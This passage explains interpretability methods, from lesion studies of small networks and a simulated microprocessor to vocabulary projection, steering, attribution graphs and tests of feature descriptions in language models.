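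Removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections made almost no difference, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". An input neuron excited it, while its connection to itself inhibited it and kept the network from choosing it. Without that inhibition, the network chose "no action" too often and scored lower. Removing the excitatory input as well restored the score, because neuron 0 then stayed quiet even without the inhibition.

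Neurologists call a similar phenomenon the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion reverses some or all of the deficit caused by the first. Fakhar and Hilgetag's network could not learn or adjust after damage, so its recovery must have come from the arrangement of its connections. One explanation for the effect in animals is, similarly, that the first lesion leaves two competing areas out of balance and the second restores it.

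The 51 connections have more than 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to test, so Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. The self-connection had a high value and the exciting input a negative one, so the network did better without that input on average. Single lesions had missed this harmful effect because the inhibition normally cancelled it. The estimates also ranked neuron 0 as the most important neuron, although the otherwise intact network played about as well without it. Its high value must therefore come from networks that had already lost other parts. Including such networks helps to find hidden interactions, but badly damaged networks may work very differently from intact ones, so a high Shapley value doesn't mean that a unit matters much in normal operation.

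Fakhar and Hilgetag say that Shapley values show how much a unit contributes but not what it computes. They explained neuron 0 by following its connections and recording its activity, which was possible because they knew it represented "no action". *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates another limitation with an orchestra. A single violinist gets a small value because the other string players can cover for them, and the value doesn't show when in the piece the violinist contributes.

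The method is also harder to use on brains, where researchers can rarely choose every combination of lesions. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* applies it to people who have had strokes, whose damage often covers several regions. The data include only the combinations that strokes happen to produce.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Researchers rarely know enough about a brain to check whether a conclusion from a lesion is correct. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understand. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles. It has 3,510 transistors, and its wiring diagram is complete. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the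 processor's behaviours.

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. By the usual reasoning, a transistor that stopped only *Donkey Kong* would be a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". They call this conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use.

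A faulty adder shows how such a selective deficit can arise. Suppose the damage prevents it from carrying a one. In binary, 1 + 2 is 01 + 10, which needs no carrying and still gives 11, or 3. But 1 + 3 is 01 + 11, and without the carry the adder gives 10, or 2, instead of 100, or 4. If only one game needs that carry while starting up, only that game will fail, even though the adder has no special connection with it.

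Tuning curves were no better. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as an impulse, and plotted how often a transistor switched against the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five shown as examples had no direct role in setting it, and their tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game. Other standard analyses found real signals, including the processor's clock, but none revealed how the processor fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction.

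The wiring diagram showed exactly where every transistor's output went. Jonas and Kording could use it to simulate the processor, but it was not enough to explain the processor either. An automatic analysis of the connections did little more than sort the transistors into types.

There are good reasons to doubt that these failures apply to brains. Jonas and Kording themselves note that neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors, and that brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. A general-purpose processor is also especially ill-suited to this kind of lesion study. The games differ in their programs, which are stored outside the processor, so one would not expect to find hardware for a particular game. Brains may have more specialised parts, in which case a selective deficit would be more informative.

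The experiments were also cruder than most work in neuroscience. The simulation could not receive input from a player, and each lesion had only two possible outcomes for each game. A neuroscientist would normally examine how a behaviour changed and choose tasks that test a particular hypothesis. Fakhar and Hilgetag take the result as evidence against lesioning one element at a time. But lesioning combinations would probably not have solved the main problem, since a better ranking of the transistors would still not identify an adder.

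Jonas and Kording reply that the processor should in many ways have been easier to understand than a brain, because it has one type of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment. The methods' failure on the processor makes it harder to assume, without a separate test, that they work on brains, though it does not prove that they fail there. Jonas and Kording also suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. A lesion that produced wrong sums might then have led them to the adder, though they would first have needed to suspect that the processor adds numbers.

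## How are the input side and output side of an AI feature measured?

Researchers with a language model's weights have the same full access to it that Jonas and Kording had to their microprocessor. They can describe a unit's input side from its incoming weights or from the texts that activate it. They can describe its output side from its outgoing weights or by changing its activity and observing the effects. These methods can give considerably different results, mainly because only some of them follow the unit's signal through the rest of the model.

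### What activates a unit

A feature that uses ReLU is active when wᵢ · x + bᵢ > 0, which holds for every residual stream vector on one side of a flat boundary. Some sparse autoencoders instead use JumpReLU, which keeps a feature at zero until its input passes a threshold, or TopK, which keeps only the k most active features on. Under TopK, a feature can turn off because others are stronger, even if its own input has not changed. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) treats a unit's receptive field as the regions where the unit is active, and points out that the choice of activation rule limits the possible shapes of those regions. If each feature is supposed to match one concept, the rule also limits the shapes a concept can have.

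An encoder direction is only a list of numbers, so researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that researchers often include a few texts that activate the feature less strongly, and that the resulting description depends on the dataset. In some autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2, up to 29% of the features never activated on the texts used.

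The top examples also cover only one end of a feature's range of activity. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore shows texts at intervals from a feature's maximum activity down to zero. One feature in the paper was involved in the model's recall of which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name, so someone who read only the top examples might never connect it with basketball.

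Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity on a grid, which is effectively a two-dimensional tuning curve. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They had mistaken it for a feature that represents sums ending in 5 because of what came next in ordinary text examples. The grid distinguishes the two, since a feature for sums ending in 5 would also respond to 7 + 8.

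### From outgoing weights to words

Vocabulary projection is a quick way to see which words a unit's output vector (its outgoing weights or decoder direction) favours. To score the tokens, a language model multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per token. A researcher can apply the same matrix directly to a unit's output vector v:

s = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

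The highest entries of s belong to the tokens the unit promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, is applied here to v alone, but in the model it rescales everything in the stream together. The projection therefore ranks tokens but does not give the size of the change in a real run. Computing the projection requires only one matrix multiplication and no text.

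Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is most active on texts about competition in business and finance. Its output promotes the idea of war. The two sides together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither side would suggest alone.

A much simpler "war" neuron shows what vocabulary projection leaves out. Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates, all zero apart from this neuron's contribution, and there is no normalisation. The neuron has an activation of 2 and an output vector of (0, 1, −1), so it adds (0, 2, −2) to the stream. The token vectors are (0, 2, 0) for "war" and (0, 0, 2) for "peace". Their dot products with the neuron's contribution are 4 and −4, so the neuron raises the logit for "war" by 4 and lowers the logit for "peace" by 4.

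A neuron in a later layer reads the second coordinate, which is now 2, and writes back −0.5 times that value. This lowers the coordinate to 1, so the stream ends as (0, 1, −2):

| | Second coordinate | Third coordinate | "War" | "Peace" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first neuron | 2 | −2 | +4 | −4 |
| After the later neuron | 1 | −2 | +2 | −4 |

The first neuron's direct effect on "war" is 4, but its total effect is 2 because it has an indirect effect of −2 through the later neuron. Vocabulary projection uses only the first neuron's output vector, so it would give the same result without the later neuron.

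Other measurements include the later neuron. The gradient is the rate at which a token's score changes as the unit's activity changes, and a researcher can calculate it through all the later layers. Ablation and steering change the activity itself and let the rest of the model run. Applied to this example, the methods give the following changes in score:

| Measurement | "War" | "Peace" | Kind of effect |
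|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector projected onto the tokens, times activation | +4 | −4 | Direct |
| Gradient through all layers, times activation | +2 | −4 | Total, estimated from a tiny change |
| Ablation, from 2 to 0 | −2 | +4 | Total |
| Steering, from 2 to 4 | +2 | −4 | Total |

The last three agree here because every step is linear. In a real model, the gradient only approximates ablation. It is popular because one backward pass gives the gradients for every unit, whereas ablation requires a separate run for each. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists approximation errors and the need for non-zero gradients among the drawbacks of such shortcuts.

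### The other meaning of "projective field"

For a sparse autoencoder feature, the decoder direction takes the place of a neuron's outgoing weights, but the two are not quite equivalent. A neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream, while a sparse autoencoder sits outside the model and approximates a vector that is already there. The decoder direction is therefore the part of that vector attributed to the feature.

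This matches a second use of "projective field", from generative models, which explain data as the product of hidden causes. *From pixels to planning* (2024) uses the term for the change in the predicted input when a hidden state changes, and calls it "the complement of receptive fields". The paper measures this in a four-level model of handwritten digits by switching a state and subtracting the original image from the new one. Switching a state at one of the upper levels changed the image all over the digit, while changes at the lower levels stayed within a small patch.

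In this sense, the projective field runs from a unit back to the data, rather than forward to the next cells as in Lehky and Sejnowski's usage. The decoder equation, x ≈ c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ, has the generative form. If fᵢ rises by 1, the reconstruction changes by dᵢ, regardless of how later layers would use the change. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* gives nearly the same equation for sparse coding, a theory of the visual cortex that Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s. There the data are small images, and each image is a sum of basis functions, or component patterns, multiplied by coefficients that are mostly close to zero.

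The vocabulary is not consistent. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) applies the term "receptive fields" to the basis functions themselves, which are projective fields in the generative sense. The two often look alike, but they need not be identical. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, so that the basis functions overlap. Overlap is what forces reading and writing apart, as two features in two dimensions can show:

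d₁ = (1, 0),  d₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

If their activities are 2 and 1, the vector is 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8). Reading feature 1 with its own decoder direction gives 2.6, which is too high because d₂ partly points the same way. The encoder direction w₁ = (1, −0.75) is at right angles to d₂ and gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct activity. A good detector for feature 1 must therefore subtract some of the second coordinate, even though feature 1 does not write to it. With more features than dimensions, no direction can cancel all the other features, which is one reason autoencoders need thresholds and sparse activity.

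A receptive field can also have explanations other than a generative one. *Discovering Multiple Constraints that are Frequently Approximately Satisfied* (2013) reports that a different kind of model can learn quite similar receptive fields. Its units represent regularities in the data and signal to higher levels only when the data break them. Units with similar receptive fields in the two kinds of model would therefore send signals with nearly opposite meanings.

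Transcoders come closer to the forward sense. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input. Its decoder directions therefore approximate additions to the residual stream, though they don't capture how later layers process those additions.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

A neuron reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so researchers can compare its incoming and outgoing weights directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The later neuron in the "war" example has a similarity of −1, because it reads the second coordinate and then reduces it.

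Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, made this comparison for the neurons of 12 language models. Many recent models use gated neurons, which have two sets of incoming weights. If x is the normalised residual stream, the neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · x) · (w_in · x) · w_out

to the stream. Swish resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. The product can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector and the promoted and suppressed tokens in a vocabulary projection change places.

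Gerstner and Schütze sorted the neurons into six classes, counting a similarity as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below -0.5. The sign of the similarity between the gate and output weights doesn't affect a neuron's class, because reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

| Similarity of w_in and w_out | Gate similar to output, up to sign | Gate unrelated to output |
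|---|---|---|
| Positive | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Negative | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Near zero | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

An enrichment neuron adds more of what it detects, and a depletion neuron removes some of it. The "conditional" versions do the same when a separate gate condition holds. A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction by an amount that depends on w_in. An orthogonal output neuron writes something unrelated to either input.

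In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of neurons wrote along a direction they read, rising to about half in some early-middle layers. More than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the typical similarity between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative near the end of the network.

An enrichment neuron and a depletion neuron for the word "review" could have nearly the same top examples, like the two hypothetical "French" features, but comparing their weights would show the difference with almost no computation.

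The comparison can also mislead. One neuron near the end of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the weights of a depletion neuron for "again". But on words such as "once", where "again" would be a plausible continuation, it made "again" more likely. This happened because of the dip in Swish. When the signal for "again" was weak, the gate input was slightly negative, which made Swish's output slightly negative too. This reversed the sign of the whole product, so the neuron promoted "again" instead of suppressing it.

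Vectors at right angles can also represent the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of zero, but each has a similarity of about 0.7 to (1, 1). A neuron that uses one of these vectors as its gate weights and the other as its input weights activates strongly and positively only when both are present, so it checks for (1, 1) twice. Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons that seemed to work this way. They chose case studies that were easy to interpret, all from the last layers, and left ablations for later work. The classes therefore describe how the weights are arranged, and the roles proposed for them in the model remain hypotheses.

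### Neurons that act through normalisation

The "war" example ignored normalisation, which some neurons rely on for most of their effect. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a group of neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons because changing their activity affected how spread out the model's predictions were. These neurons had large outgoing weights, which training normally discourages, yet vocabulary projection showed almost no preference among tokens.

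The unembedding matrix mapped roughly a dozen of its 768 input directions to nearly zero. The entropy neurons wrote almost entirely along these directions, which lengthened the residual stream vector without directly changing any score. The final LayerNorm then divided the whole vector by a larger number, which shrank the differences between all the scores.

With the token vectors from before, the first coordinate has no direct effect on the score of either "war" or "peace". Suppose that the stream is (0, 4, −3), that normalisation divides it by its length, and that these are the only two tokens. The length is 5, so the scores are 1.6 and −1.2, and the model gives "war" a probability of 94%. If a neuron then adds 12 to the first coordinate, the length becomes 13, the scores shrink to about 0.62 and −0.46, and the probability of "war" falls to 75%. Vocabulary projection of this neuron gives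 zero for both tokens, so it misses this change.

(Real LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, but the effect is similar.)

To measure the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average and recorded the absolute change in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. They then repeated this while holding the divisor in LayerNorm at its original value. The first measurement gives the total effect (TE) and the second the direct effect (DE), so

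share of the effect through normalisation = 1 − DE/TE

Across 25,600 tokens of text, 100 randomly chosen neurons showed no significant difference between their direct and total effects. The difference was substantial for the six entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

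What counts as a direct effect therefore depends on what the researcher holds fixed. These entropy neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer can alter their signal. If a researcher defined the direct effect as everything that skips later layers, and allowed normalisation to respond, an entropy neuron's whole effect would be direct. Vocabulary projection would miss most of that effect.

### Gradients and attribution graphs

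Vocabulary projection describes a unit's direct effect on words, but in early and middle layers, much of its influence passes through other units. Ameisen and colleagues map these connections between units in an attribution graph, which covers one prompt and one predicted token.

They first train a transcoder whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. The graph contains the features that are active on the prompt, the input tokens, the likely output tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The connection from a source feature s to a target t has the strength

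A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activity of the source. The weight w(s→t) measures how well the source's decoder directions match the target's encoder direction, including any part that the attention mechanism carries from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues calculate it with gradients, while freezing the attention patterns and the divisors in normalisation at their values for that prompt and blocking paths through the model's other neurons. This makes the effect linear, so the incoming connections of a feature add up to its input.

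Each connection is a direct effect of one feature on another. It belongs to the source feature's output side and the target feature's input side, like Hartline's coefficients for pairs of receptors.

To estimate the influence along every path, Ameisen and colleagues add up chains of connections of all lengths:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

A² covers paths with two steps, A³ those with three, and so on. Before this calculation, the method replaces each strength with its absolute value and scales the connections into each node to add up to 1. In the "war" example, the first neuron contributes +4 to "war" and the later neuron −2, which become shares of ⅔ and ⅓. The later neuron gets all its input from the first, so the first neuron's influence is ⅔ + ⅓ × 1 = 1. This correctly traces the whole result back to the first neuron, but it doesn't show that the later neuron cancelled half of the first neuron's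 direct effect. B ranks features by importance and does not give their total effects.

B ranks influence fairly well. Across 20 prompts, it predicted how ablating a feature would change the model's output better than direct connections alone did. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between predicted influence and the measured effect of ablation was 0.72.

Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation divisors leaves some of a feature's effects out of the graph. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed, but not that the model attended to it because it had followed "Aunt". A feature's measured projective field would therefore omit any effects it has by redirecting attention or changing the divisors. The graph also leaves out inactive features, even though a feature's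 main role may be to keep another one inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found, for instance, that features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The worm recordings were similarly limited in detecting inhibition.

One might hope to avoid prompts altogether and read every connection from the weights. The dot product of one feature's decoder directions with a later feature's encoder direction gives a "virtual weight" that holds for every text. Unfortunately, with millions of features sharing one stream, many large virtual weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying each virtual weight V by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

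V · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

E is the average over many texts. If the source always has an activity of 3 when the target is active, the adjusted weight is 3V, and if the two are never active together, it is zero. The adjustment made many connections easier to interpret. However, it handles inhibition badly, because a source that always silences its target is never active with it, so the adjusted weight is zero.

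Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) states that attribution graphs only "partially" reveal a model's steps. The software library that makes the graphs, *circuit-tracer*, therefore has a separate function for setting features to chosen values and observing how the output changes.

### What steering can and cannot measure

Steering is most like the physiologists' experiments with injected current, because the rest of the model responds to the change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used steering to measure what they call token change. They ran the model on 32 random passages, held one feature at a high value, and averaged the change in each token's score across all positions. This measures the feature's total effect at that value, including effects through later layers and normalisation.

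The value is hard to choose because one that is too low barely changes the output, while one that is too high may make the text incoherent. In a separate test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared features fairly by adjusting the strength until each feature changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same overall amount, then generating text at four increasing strengths.

Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features far outside their normal range to change the model's prediction. Setting a feature to zero frequently did too little, so they set it to the negative of its normal value or lower. When they switched on an inactive feature, they often used a value much higher than it normally reaches. One likely reason is that several features share a role, so changing one leaves the others working. Later parts of the model may also compensate for the change, which is known as self-repair.

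Strong steering can produce effects that the feature never has by itself. Suppose the activation of the "war" neuron never exceeds 4 on real text. Replace the later neuron with one that stays silent until the second coordinate passes 5, then subtracts twice the excess:

| Activation of the "war" neuron | Second coordinate at first | After the later neuron | Change in "war" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | +4 |
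| 4 | 4 | 4 | +8 |
| 10 (steered) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 (steered) | 12 | −2 | −4 |

An experimenter who set the activation only to 12 would conclude that the neuron suppresses "war", although it promotes "war" on every real text. The gradient at an activation of 2 correctly describes the effect of small changes, but it doesn't show what happens beyond 5.

A very large steering vector also makes the whole stream longer, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it, just as the entropy neuron shrank the scores for "war" and "peace". Some of the resulting change may come from weakening the model's other information and have little to do with the feature's concept. Negative values raise a similar concern, because a ReLU feature cannot become negative by itself.

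An addition problem shows how far such results can be trusted. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers 36 + 59 correctly with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Only the last digit changed, which is good evidence that the features contribute to it. But when they reversed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the exact wrong answer is a poor guide to the calculation.

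Even a successful steering experiment may not be fully independent evidence for a graph. When Ameisen and colleagues test a graph, they usually hold the outputs of the model's neurons fixed over a range of layers, which blocks indirect effects within that range. They also keep attention patterns fixed. A direct connection in the graph is then almost bound to reappear in the experiment, because both come from the same decoder and encoder directions. The experiment mainly tests whether the later steps in the graph also occur.

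Measuring a feature's effect is safer when the experiment keeps the feature's activity within the range seen on real text, tests several strengths, and changes related features together if changing one alone has too little effect. The language-model equivalent of Manu and colleagues' experiment on amacrine cells would be to raise or lower a feature modestly on texts where it is already active. The result would still apply only to those kinds of text, since a feature's effect can depend on context, as a bipolar cell's did.

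## How often do descriptions drawn from inputs miss what a feature does?

How often these descriptions miss what a feature does varies greatly with the model and the kind of unit. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of about 12,000 features and neurons from language models. Descriptions drawn from activating texts predicted the effects of steering nearly as well as any other description for one set of features, but little better than chance for another.

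Such descriptions can also be wrong about what activates a unit, as researchers had already found with neurons.

### Labels that change with the dataset

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values. They did this separately for questions from Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and online novels. In the Quora data, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of a song. In one of the Wikipedia collections, its top sentences began with dates. In the novels, its top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a case.

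Any of these lists would support a confident label. Across the four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also both saw one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which nobody had reason to think the model used. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a unit to detect it.

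Part of the explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common. Ranking towns by longitude has a similar effect. The easternmost towns of mainland France are in Alsace, where many places have German names, while those of Britain are on the North Sea coast. Someone who saw only the French list might conclude that the ranking measured German influence.

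Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a label on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that neurons that promote a particular next token may be less prone to the illusion, because they probably behave consistently wherever they are active, but that it could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activity in only one kind of text.

Labels for sparse autoencoder features can be too coarse to tell the features apart, even though these features are supposed to be more selective than neurons. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested five features from one autoencoder, all with labels about coffee, on words chosen to fit each label. No feature was significantly more active on the words for its own label than on the words for the other labels.

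### Labels that failed a causal test

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL from the texts that activated them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that GPT-4 itself had scored highest. On average, 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the description.

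The original scores had been higher because they came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five with high activity and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, but "2001" will rarely appear in five random excerpts, so the error will usually go unnoticed.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. For example, the model should complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They replaced the activity of selected neurons with their activity on the same prompt with 2000 in place of 2023. If those neurons carried the year, the answer should change to 2001. On most tasks, neurons selected by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Neurons with descriptions about numbers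 did somewhat better.

This result counts against the descriptions, but not against activation as evidence. The effect was much larger when Huang and colleagues instead selected neurons whose measured activity followed the concept in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. The written descriptions must have left out some of the useful information in the activations.

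The test is also hard for a single neuron to pass. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer, so a neuron could contribute to a concept and still appear to have no effect.

### Testing descriptions on both sides

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared short descriptions that a language model wrote from three kinds of evidence: the texts that most activate a feature, vocabulary projection, and token change under steering. They also combined these methods, either by giving the language model several kinds of evidence at once or by joining the finished descriptions.

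In the input test, a language model used a feature's description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.

In the output test, the experimenters steered the model with the feature and with two random features, generating 12 short texts for each. Another language model then judged which set of texts best matched the description. Random guessing would be right one time in three.

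The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input test before the slash and the output test after it. "Neuron layers" means autoencoder features learned from those layers. The last column gives the best result for each test, and the two results sometimes came from different combinations.

| Units | Activating texts | Vocabulary projection | Token change | Best combination |
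|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 67.0 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2, neuron layers | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 56.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 37.2 / 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, single neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 87.2 / 44.6 |

Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test than those based on either kind of output evidence, but only 30% of them passed for Llama-3.1's residual-stream features. The high scores for single neurons are not directly comparable with the others, because a neuron is usually somewhat active on any sentence, so even an irrelevant description would pass about half the time. An autoencoder feature that is inactive on all ten sentences produces a tie, which counts as a failure.

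On the input test for Gemma-2's residual stream, descriptions from vocabulary projection did almost as well as those from activating texts. Vocabulary projection seems to work better with decoder directions than with encoder directions, although the encoder is what detects the feature. In a test on 64 Llama-3.1 features, 27% of descriptions based on decoder directions passed the input test, compared with 14% of those based on encoder directions, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Encoder directions may do worse because part of each one serves only to cancel overlapping features.

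Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that output-based descriptions are better on the output test, but the results are mixed. Vocabulary projection beat activating texts by about 7 points for Gemma-2's residual stream and 9 points for Llama's neurons. For Llama-3.1's residual stream, token change tied with activating texts, and vocabulary projection did worse. In three other sets of features, from Llama-3.1's neuron layers and from GPT-2, the better output-based method led by 3.5 and 4.3 points in two sets and trailed by 0.7 in the third. Each of those scores had a margin of error of 2 to 3 points.

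The raw output scores also exaggerate how often the judge recognised a feature's effect, since some of its guesses were right. If the judge recognises the effect in a share p of cases and guesses evenly in the rest, its score is

s = p + (1 − p)/3, so p = (3s − 1)/2

This gives a rough estimate of how often each kind of description identified the effect:

| Units | Activating texts | Best description of any kind |
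|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, residual stream | 24% | 50% |
| Gemma-2, neuron layers | 3% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1, residual stream | 58% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, single neurons | 5% | 19% |

In Gemma-2's residual stream, descriptions of the texts that activate a feature identified its effect about half as often as the best alternative did. They did so about a tenth as often in Gemma-2's neuron layers and almost as often in Llama-3.1's residual stream. Even the best descriptions often failed, perhaps because steering with some features produces no change that a reader could recognise, so a failure does not necessarily mean that a description left something out.

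The design of the output test may also favour output-based descriptions. The output-based methods used the tokens that a feature suppresses as well as those it promotes, information that activating texts do not contain. Including the suppressed tokens would help the judge recognise texts produced by negative steering, and two of the four steering values were negative.

Human ratings provide some support. Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features. They generally preferred descriptions based on activating texts for inputs, vocabulary projection for outputs, and a combination of methods for both. Vocabulary projection did slightly worse on outputs than the automatic test had suggested. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this may be because people find it hard to notice subtle changes across many texts.

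Combining evidence also seems to help with image models. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gave a model an empty image, switched on one visual feature and asked the model to describe what it saw. Descriptions improved on four measures when the model also received the images that most activated the feature.

### When both descriptions are good but different

Input and output descriptions of the same feature can both be accurate but differ in meaning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features, half from the residual stream and half from neuron layers, using vocabulary projection to produce the output descriptions. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they were complementary; one feature, for example, was active on business texts and promoted "war". In another 23% the output description was more abstract, and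 in the remaining 13% the two had no clear relation. For one feature in this last group, the input description was about notable places, organisations and events, while the output description was about self-reflection and purpose.

The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests. A description of a feature's inputs is more likely to pass the output test if the feature's effects resemble its inputs, so 41% probably overstates how often the descriptions would agree for features in general.

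Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found agreement in a smaller share of features. They built an AI agent that describes a feature's inputs and outputs separately, tests both descriptions, and revises them for up to ten rounds. It also looks for a link between them. Of 250 residual-stream features from Gemma-2, 215 had input and output descriptions that passed the tests:

- In 29%, both descriptions expressed the same concept. One feature was active on construction materials and promoted words such as "mortar" and "limestone".
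- In 64%, the concepts differed but had a recognisable link. A feature active on "tourism" promoted destinations such as Malibu and Kauai.
- In 7%, there was no established link. A feature active on "progress" promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The difference between 41% and 29% may partly reflect a stricter standard for similarity in Liu and colleagues' work. They counted a feature that is active on legal citations and promotes "Code", "amended" and "statutes" as having two different concepts, though another reader might reasonably call the two similar. They also measured outputs by steering, usually in texts that activated the feature, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues used vocabulary projection for their comparison.

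Completely unrelated descriptions were uncommon in both comparisons. A label based on inputs will often identify roughly the right subject, but may not be enough to predict what the feature promotes. The 7% may be too low because the agent had several chances to find a link, and a language model can probably connect almost any two topics. One feature was active on "alone" and promoted "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", which Liu and colleagues explained as isolation evoking negative emotion.

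Their agent's output descriptions scored 66.7% on a test of how well they matched the tokens that steering promoted, while token change scored 27.8%. However, the agent revised its descriptions using feedback from the same kind of score, so we would expect some improvement. The two papers' output tests also differ, so the 66.7% is not comparable with the scores in the earlier table.

### Features that seemed to have no inputs

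A feature is "dead" if it never activates on the texts researchers have tried. A dead feature has no activating examples to describe, but it still has a decoder direction, which researchers can use to study how it would affect the model's output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features from Gemma-2 that had no recorded activations on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their top examples. For each feature, they had a language model write 150 sentences based on the feature's output descriptions. They also made 1,450 sequences from the tokens that the feature promoted or suppressed most, assuming that some of these might also activate it.

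The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those in the neuron layers. In nearly three-quarters of the successful cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. The written sentences succeeded in only 12% of cases.

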